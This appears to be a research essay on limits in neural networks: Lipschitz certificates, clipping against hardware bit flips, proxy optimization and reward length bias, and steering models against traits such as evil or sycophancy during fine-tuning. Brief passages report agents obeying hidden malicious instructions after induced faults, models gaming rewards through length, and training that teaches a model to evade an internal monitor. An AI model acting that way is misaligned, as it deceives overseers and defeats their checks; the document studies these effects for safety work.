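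An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. A Lipschitz bound limits this by limiting how fast the network's output can change. A function F has a Lipschitz bound L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The bound for a whole network is at most the product of the bounds for its layers. If the first layer can at most double the distance between two inputs, the second can at most triple it and the third always halves it, the network can multiply the distance by at most 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the bound is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. The common ReLU function, max(0, x), has a bound of 1.

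The product can grow quickly with depth. Fifty layers with a bound of 1.5 each give about 640 million, although the network's true sensitivity may be far lower. Designers therefore usually build every layer with a bound of 1, which keeps the product at 1 however deep the network is (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

### The certified radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Its margin is the gap between the top two scores. If the input moves by a distance d, the vector of scores moves by at most L · d. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise the second by the same amount. Changing each by 1 closes the gap by 2, but moves the vector by only √(1² + 1²) = √2. A movement of length L · d can therefore close the gap by at most √2 · L · d, and the answer can't change as long as

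d < margin / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) used this result to certify neural networks. If the scores are 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog" and L is 1, the certified radius is 2/1.41 = 1.41. If L is 10, the radius is 0.141. Multiplying every score by 10 wouldn't change the radius, because that multiplies both the margin and L by 10.

The proof covers every change within the radius, including any that an attacker has searched for. Computing the certificate takes one pass through the network. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, can make the network harder to fool but gives no guarantee against untried attacks. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, requires many passes and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

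A ceiling on activations gives no comparable protection. The function clip(1000x, 0, 6) stays between 0 and 6, but it covers that whole range as x goes from 0 to 0.006, which gives it a Lipschitz bound of 1,000. Knowing the range would help only if a change of 6 were too small to affect the answer. Conversely, the function f(x) = x has a Lipschitz bound of 1 but an unlimited range. Clips like the one in DeepSeek-V4 therefore limit the size of an activation without making it less sensitive to the input.

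### Building and training bounded networks

Designers can enforce the bound with a penalty or build it into the network. One such penalty, added to the training loss, is a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. It is zero when W is orthogonal, meaning that W preserves the length of every vector. But training trades this penalty off against accuracy in classifying images, so W usually ends up only close to orthogonal and the layer's bound may exceed 1.

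The alternative is to compute W from other parameters using a formula that always gives a bound of at most 1. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so training can change θ freely without breaking the bound.

A low Lipschitz bound L guarantees little robustness if the margins are tiny. Brau and colleagues note that a bounded network trained without attention to its margins gives certified radii that are correct but close to zero. One remedy is to penalize any training image whose margin is below √2 · L times the desired radius.

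Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results for Lipschitz networks on four standard image benchmarks. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was up to 8 percent higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt has 1 to 2 billion parameters and was still improving with size. It updates its orthogonal matrices directly, using an approximation that introduces small errors. At the end of every pass through the data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

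A radius of 1 is small for a large image. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change each one by 0.0026, or about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 would also use up the whole radius. A sticker or a slight rotation can change the image by much more, so the certificate doesn't cover those changes.

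The certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that it will give every similar image the same wrong label.

Lipschitz bounds are largely unavailable for language models for now. In a standard attention layer, the input determines both the values that the layer combines and the weights it gives them. The output can therefore change arbitrarily fast as the input changes, so the layer has no Lipschitz bound. Researchers have designed attention layers with such a bound, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with certified radii comparable to those of other image networks.

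### Range restriction against bit flips

Cosmic rays, aging chips and manufacturing defects can flip single bits in a computer. The damage depends on which bit flips. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) note in *RangeGuard* that flipping the highest exponent bit in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping a fraction bit instead changes a number by at most half its size.

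Neural networks usually tolerate small errors, so it may be enough to make large errors small. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, proposed Ranger, which does this. They ran a fifth of the training data through each network and recorded the largest activation in every activation layer. When the network is in use, Ranger clips any activation above its layer's recorded maximum. The arithmetic resembles activation capping in language models, but Ranger applies a single upper limit to every number in a layer and is meant to correct accidental errors.

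Clipping only the activation layers can let through large errors from the steps between them. Suppose one activation layer has a limit of 10 and the next has a limit of 1,000. Between them, a pooling step picks the largest of several values, and an error changes its output from 2 to 1,026. The next clip reduces this only to 1,000. Since the pooling step's inputs are all at most 10, its correct output can't exceed 10 either, so Ranger applies the first limit to that step too and reduces the faulty value to 10.

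Chen and colleagues tested Ranger by flipping random bits during computation, thousands of times per network, using images that each network normally handled correctly. The table shows how often the flips caused a wrong label or a large steering error.

| Networks | Bits flipped | Without Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 image classifiers | 1 | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| 2 steering networks for cars | 1 | 23.76% | 2.49% |
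| 2 image classifiers | 2 to 5 | 47.55% | 0.87% |
| 2 steering networks for cars | 2 to 5 | 58.38% | 6.97% |

In one case, an error changed a steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91. Ranger increased computation by about 0.5 percent and didn't lower accuracy when there were no errors. Normal values rarely exceeded the limits, and when they did, Ranger changed them only slightly. Setting out-of-range values to 0 instead made one network misclassify three of five test images.

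Chen and colleagues didn't test errors in memory, which they assumed other hardware would correct. They also left out the last layer, where range restriction doesn't help because the layer's values directly determine the answer. A wrong score can be the highest even when it is within the normal range.

### Later work on hardware faults

One limit per layer is too loose for many neurons. If a layer's largest normal value is 50, a fault can still push a neuron that normally never exceeds 2 up to 50. *FitAct* (Ghavami, Sadati et al., 2021) therefore learns a separate limit for every neuron. At a fault rate of 3 in a million, an image classifier with these limits kept 85 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent without faults. The paper reports that Ranger gave almost no protection at this rate, but it describes Ranger as setting large values to 0, so the comparison may not reflect the original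 method.

*Global Clipper* (2024) extended range restriction to the attention layers of image transformers, but *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods still missed important layers in language models. In its tests, which flipped exponent bits in Llama 2 7B during math problems, the best earlier method left 1.25 percent of answers corrupted, compared with 0.19 percent for its own method.

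Limits can also do harm when there are no faults. When Sun and colleagues applied limits from one dataset to questions from another, the share of correct answers fell by 1.1 to 1.8 percent. Without protection, single bit flips corrupted 0.9 to 3 percent of answers, so badly chosen limits could do about as much harm as the faults they guard against.

Sun and colleagues solve this by recording the range of activations while the model produces the first token of an answer. They double that range and use it to clip activations for the remaining tokens. In more than 11 million tests on seven models, this reduced corrupted answers by 93 percent on average and added 3.4 percent to the running time.

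The first token has no range limits, but Sun and colleagues argue that faults there are rare because producing it takes less than 9 percent of the running time. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that faults while a model reads the prompt or produces the first token do more damage than later ones. These faults can be both rare and more damaging, but the risk would be greater for a long prompt with a short answer, because the first token then takes a larger share of the running time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that eliminating corruption entirely may require running computations twice.

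RangeGuard gives a firmer limit on errors in memory. It divides the possible values into ranges and stores a compact error-correcting code for the range of each number. If a flipped bit moves a number into another range, the memory system restores the right range and substitutes a typical value from it. As long as no more than two numbers in a 32-byte block change range, the remaining error can't exceed the width of the range. Whether the network tolerates that error still has to be tested. In Ko and colleagues' tests, a small protected Llama model stayed accurate when one bit in a million flipped, whereas a single flip in a critical place could ruin the unprotected model.

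### Random faults and chosen ones

Range restriction can be very effective on average because random faults aren't chosen to evade it. It misses faults that leave every number within its normal range. These usually do little harm, but some may matter. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two random bits in one weight of a language model acting as an agent. Some faults left the model fluent but made it use wrong numbers or take the wrong action. The study didn't test range restriction, so it is unclear how many of these faults it would have caught.

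They also measured how often the agent obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working with. Averaged over random faults, the rate hardly changed, from 32.7 to 32.5 percent in one model. They then reran the whole test with a fault that had made an attack succeed. The rate rose from 31 to 43 percent, and from 57 to 92 percent in simulated Slack workspaces. The agent completed its ordinary tasks about as often as before, so a routine performance check would not have revealed the fault.

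Attackers can also cause such faults deliberately. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) lists attacks such as Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, among the threats to language models. The privacy and Lipschitz proofs hold even when an attacker chooses the worst example or image within the proofs' assumptions. Ranger's 0.44 percent, however, is an average over random flips, and an attacker who could choose which bits to flip would need only one flip that worked.

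## How optimization shifts to what is left unbounded

Training, like an attacker, can exploit whatever a clamp leaves unbounded. It strengthens whatever raises the score, so if a clamp blocks one way of raising it, training can strengthen another.

### A cap on one of two features

Suppose a score rises with two features of an answer, x and y, which might be its length and how much it flatters the user. Each unit of x adds 10 to the score and each unit of y adds 8. Something also makes the features costly, such as a KL penalty, and the system maximizes

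10x + 8y − (x² + xy + y²).

The optimizer raises each feature until a small further increase would lose as much as it gains. This gives 2x + y = 10 for x and x + 2y = 8 for y, so x = 4 and y = 2.

With a cap of 2 on x, the condition for y becomes 2 + 2y = 8, so y rises from 2 to 3. The shift comes from the term xy, which raises the penalty on each feature as the other increases. Without that term, y would be 4 with or without the cap. If the term were negative, so that more of one feature reduced the penalty on the other, the cap would lower both x and y.

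Whether the cap helps depends on how harmful the substitute is. The table assumes that each unit of x does 1 unit of harm.

| Harm per unit of y | Total harm without the cap | Total harm with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 |

The cap increases total harm when a unit of y does more than twice as much harm as a unit of x. A tighter cap that holds x at 0 raises y to 4 and has the same threshold. A designer who measures only x would see it fall by half in every row.

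### Paying for measured work

Economists found the same shift in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simple case, the worker will work a set number of hours for a fixed wage and does not mind how they are divided. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, an hour spent there earns more, so the worker moves all the hours to it. An employer who needs both tasks done does better to pay the fixed wage. This can explain fixed wages even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. Teachers are the usual example, since pay based on test scores may draw time away from encouraging curiosity.

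Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. Capping x therefore has much the same effect as rewarding y.

### Proxies that omit something

Designing a reward for an AI system is closely related to this problem, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens when the reward leaves out some of what people value. Their model makes these assumptions:

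- The world has L attributes, and people's utility rises continuously with each of them.
- Resources are limited. The constraint tightens as any attribute rises, so once resources run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
- The system raises the proxy to its highest possible value, or as close as it can get.

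Their first theorem states that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above that value, the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below 0, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18. As the system raises revenue and engagement together, utility can climb to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to 0.

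The second theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing a proxy causes unlimited harm. For every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility to u or below, however low u is. If the set is not closed and bounded for some u, this harm is no longer guaranteed for every proxy.

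Among the possible states with utility of at least u, the proxy has a maximum value. From a state with that value, the system can lower an omitted attribute and raise the proxy further. Any state with a higher proxy value must have utility below u, so the optimization ends in such a state.

For example, suppose two attributes, a and c, satisfy a + c ≤ 0, and utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−c), so each further loss in an attribute lowers utility by more. Utility is −2 when both are 0. If the proxy counts only a, optimizing it pushes c to its lower limit to make room for a higher a. The final utility is about −20 if c can fall to −3, and about −22,000 if c can fall to −10.

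Limits on the attributes can help or hurt, depending on where they apply. The table shows the result of maximizing the recommender's proxy under different limits.

| Limit | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue at most 5 | 5 | 8.7 | 0 | 0 | 13.7 |
| Diversity and well-being at least 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
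| Diversity and well-being fixed at 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |

Capping revenue alone makes the outcome slightly worse, because the freed resources go to engagement. Capping both revenue and engagement at 5 would leave enough resources for a utility of 20. The theorem would then no longer apply, since the proxy would stop rising once both attributes reached their caps.

The last row is one of the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. If the system keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy values the other attributes as people do, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. They acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Another remedy is for people to revise the proxy regularly, so that it always covers what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes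 the world slowly relative to the pace of revisions. Under further assumptions about the shape of utility and the constraint, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

### Response length

In language model training, response length is a well-studied example of a feature that can raise the reward without improving the answer. *ODIN* (2024) trained reward models on human preferences between chatbot answers. In the test data, people preferred the longer answer 66 percent of the time. The ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer 86.8 percent of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 39.3 percent of the time when it was the shorter one.

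The paper then trained Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, against this reward and tested several remedies. GPT-4 judged the answers, and because it also favors longer answers, the paper compared models at similar average lengths. A stronger KL penalty kept answers from getting longer but made them less likely to beat the original model's.

Clipping the reward to a range from −c to c gave better answers at close to the original length, but only for some values of c. With c = 1, the clip could hinder learning because it also removed the incentive to write better answers. A penalty of α per token also improved the trade-off between quality and length, but the relationship between reward and length changes during training, so a fixed α may be too weak at one stage and too strong at another.

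Changing the reward model worked better than the length penalty. The new model gave each answer two scores, and training pushed one to correlate with length and the other not to. The chatbot then trained only on the second score, which had a correlation of −0.03 with length. That score's accuracy on human preferences was 69.2 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for the ordinary reward model. In a small study, human raters also preferred the resulting chatbot. But when the preferred answer was the shorter one, the second score was higher for it only 45.4 percent of the time, so removing the overall correlation did not remove all the length bias.

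Length has proved hard to remove from rewards in later work. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best method tested lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.533 to 0.468. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects optimization to others. It notes that a length penalty in an earlier study shortened answers. But in 11 of 12 settings, length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variance in the reward implied by the trained model's probabilities.

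A length limit can also lower accuracy. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) gradually reduced the reward for reasoning longer than about 8,000 tokens, until it reached zero at 16,000. The reasoning became much shorter, but accuracy fell from 24.6 to 20.9 percent, perhaps because some tasks needed many steps.

Other limits did not have this drawback. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's chat score from 77.2 to 92.8. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model that lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. A penalty on repeated phrases shortened the reasoning and improved results, which suggests that the repetition was useless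 and that nothing equally harmful replaced it.

### Integrator windup

Control engineers face a related problem when a controller's output has a limit but an internal number does not. For example, a heater might need to warm a room from 10 to 20 degrees. Its controller sets the power, in percent, to an accumulated term plus 20 times the current error in degrees. The accumulated term grows by 1 each minute for every degree of error, so even a small error eventually gets a response. Full power warms the room by half a degree a minute, and 30 percent power holds its temperature steady.

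At the start, the formula gives 200 percent power, but the heater can supply only 100. The room takes 20 minutes to warm up, and the error averages 5 degrees over that time, so the accumulated term reaches 100. When the room reaches 20 degrees, the error is zero but the controller still runs the heater at full power. The accumulated term shrinks only while the room is too warm, so the temperature overshoots by about 2.4 degrees. Engineers call this integrator windup.

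The standard remedies limit the accumulated term as well as the output. The controller can stop accumulating while the output is at its limit, or keep the term within its own range. It can also reduce the term based on the gap between the power it requested and the power the heater delivered. Raising the target gradually helps too. If the controller in this example stops accumulating while the heater is at full power, the term stays at 0 until the room reaches 15 degrees. This reduces the overshoot to about 0.3 degrees, but the room takes about 12 minutes longer to reach its target.

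In PPO, a sample stops pushing its probability ratio up once the ratio passes the clip limit. With other clamps, training can keep building up a change that the clamp hides.

### Clamps after training and during training

A clamp added after training acts on a fixed network, which can compensate only through the self-repair it already has, whereas a clamp present during training also affects what the network learns.

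Suppose the strength of a trait is w + s, where w comes from the model's weights and s is a constant that a clamp adds. The model starts with w = 0, and a strength of 10 fits the training data best.

| Added during training (s) | Learned by the weights (w) | Trait with the clamp | Trait after removing the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

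If developers subtract the trait during training, the weights learn more of it to compensate. When the developers stop subtracting it, the trait is stronger than if they had never done so. Adding the trait during training has the opposite effect.

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. It introduced preventative steering, in which developers deliberately push the activations toward an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. This leaves less of the trait for the weights to learn. Developers remove the push before using the model.

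Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (*Shifting the Gradient*, 2026) tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with training data full of malicious advice. Their "evil" vector v was the difference between the average activations for evil and non-evil answers. The Assistant Axis is also a difference of average activations. During three passes through the data, they added εv to each activation h at layer 20, replacing it with h + εv. They then removed the vector and had another model score the trained model's answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

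| Strength during training (ε) | Evil score after removing the vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

A random vector of the same length as the evil vector left 98 percent of the trait in place at ε = 2, so the direction matters. The method also blocked harmless learning. When the evil answers were all in capital letters, a model trained without steering wrote 99.4 percent of its letters as capitals, compared with 50.8 percent at ε = 2. Strengths of 3 or more prevented nearly all the evil but also blocked the capitals. The method was much less effective against hallucination, lowering that score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

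*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with a KL penalty across nine setups. Preventative steering better balanced suppressing unwanted traits with keeping wanted ones, but the margins of error were wide.

Steering a model during training can preserve more of what it learns than steering it afterward. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* taught the same Qwen model 1,000 new facts, which also made it hallucinate more. Without steering, the model answered 93 percent of questions about the new facts correctly. Steering the finished model to bring hallucination back to its original level cut this to 37 percent, while steering during training left it at 79 percent.

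### Removing a clamp

The example above implies that steering away from a trait during training can backfire. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found this for a model that learned to give bad medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reported a test in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona raised its share of misaligned answers from 24 to 51 percent, though with only one run per condition. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* found that subtracting a trait's vector during training strengthened sycophancy on a math task, but subtracting the "evil" vector had no such effect on a model trained to give obviously false answers.

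Training can undo the subtraction of a constant from a component by raising the component, but it can't change a component that the software resets to a constant value on every pass. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* set components linked to misaligned concepts to zero while training two models to write insecure code. After the researchers removed this clamp, one model was 18 times less misaligned than models trained without it, and the other was 6 times less misaligned. Both could still write insecure code. The researchers warn that a model might find ways around the zeroed components or learn some other unwanted behavior.

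In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) discouraged fine-tuning from strengthening a small set of features and reduced this kind of misalignment by up to 95 percent. Blocking a direction doesn't always work. Grant and colleagues removed the part of the training signal that lay along the evil direction, without adding the vector, and the evil score after one pass through the data was 89.6, compared with 90.0 without the change. *Persona Vectors* also reports that when activations along a trait's direction were penalized, the trait seemed to move into other directions. More generally, training against an internal monitor can teach a model to evade it.

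Further training can also weaken a clamp that developers add to a trained model. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into the weights of five models, for example to suppress refusals. It reports that fine-tuning can bring back the original behavior without reversing the edit to the weights.

Even a clamp that works as intended can change behavior its designers did not target. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that taught hallucination and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded. In Qwen2.5-7B, preventative steering against hallucination lowered this rate from 72.3 to 4.4 percent, although the hallucination score stayed above 77. Steering a Llama model against sycophancy raised its rate from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. Each figure comes from one run. General knowledge scores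 hardly changed in either case, so a test of the models' abilities would have missed both effects.
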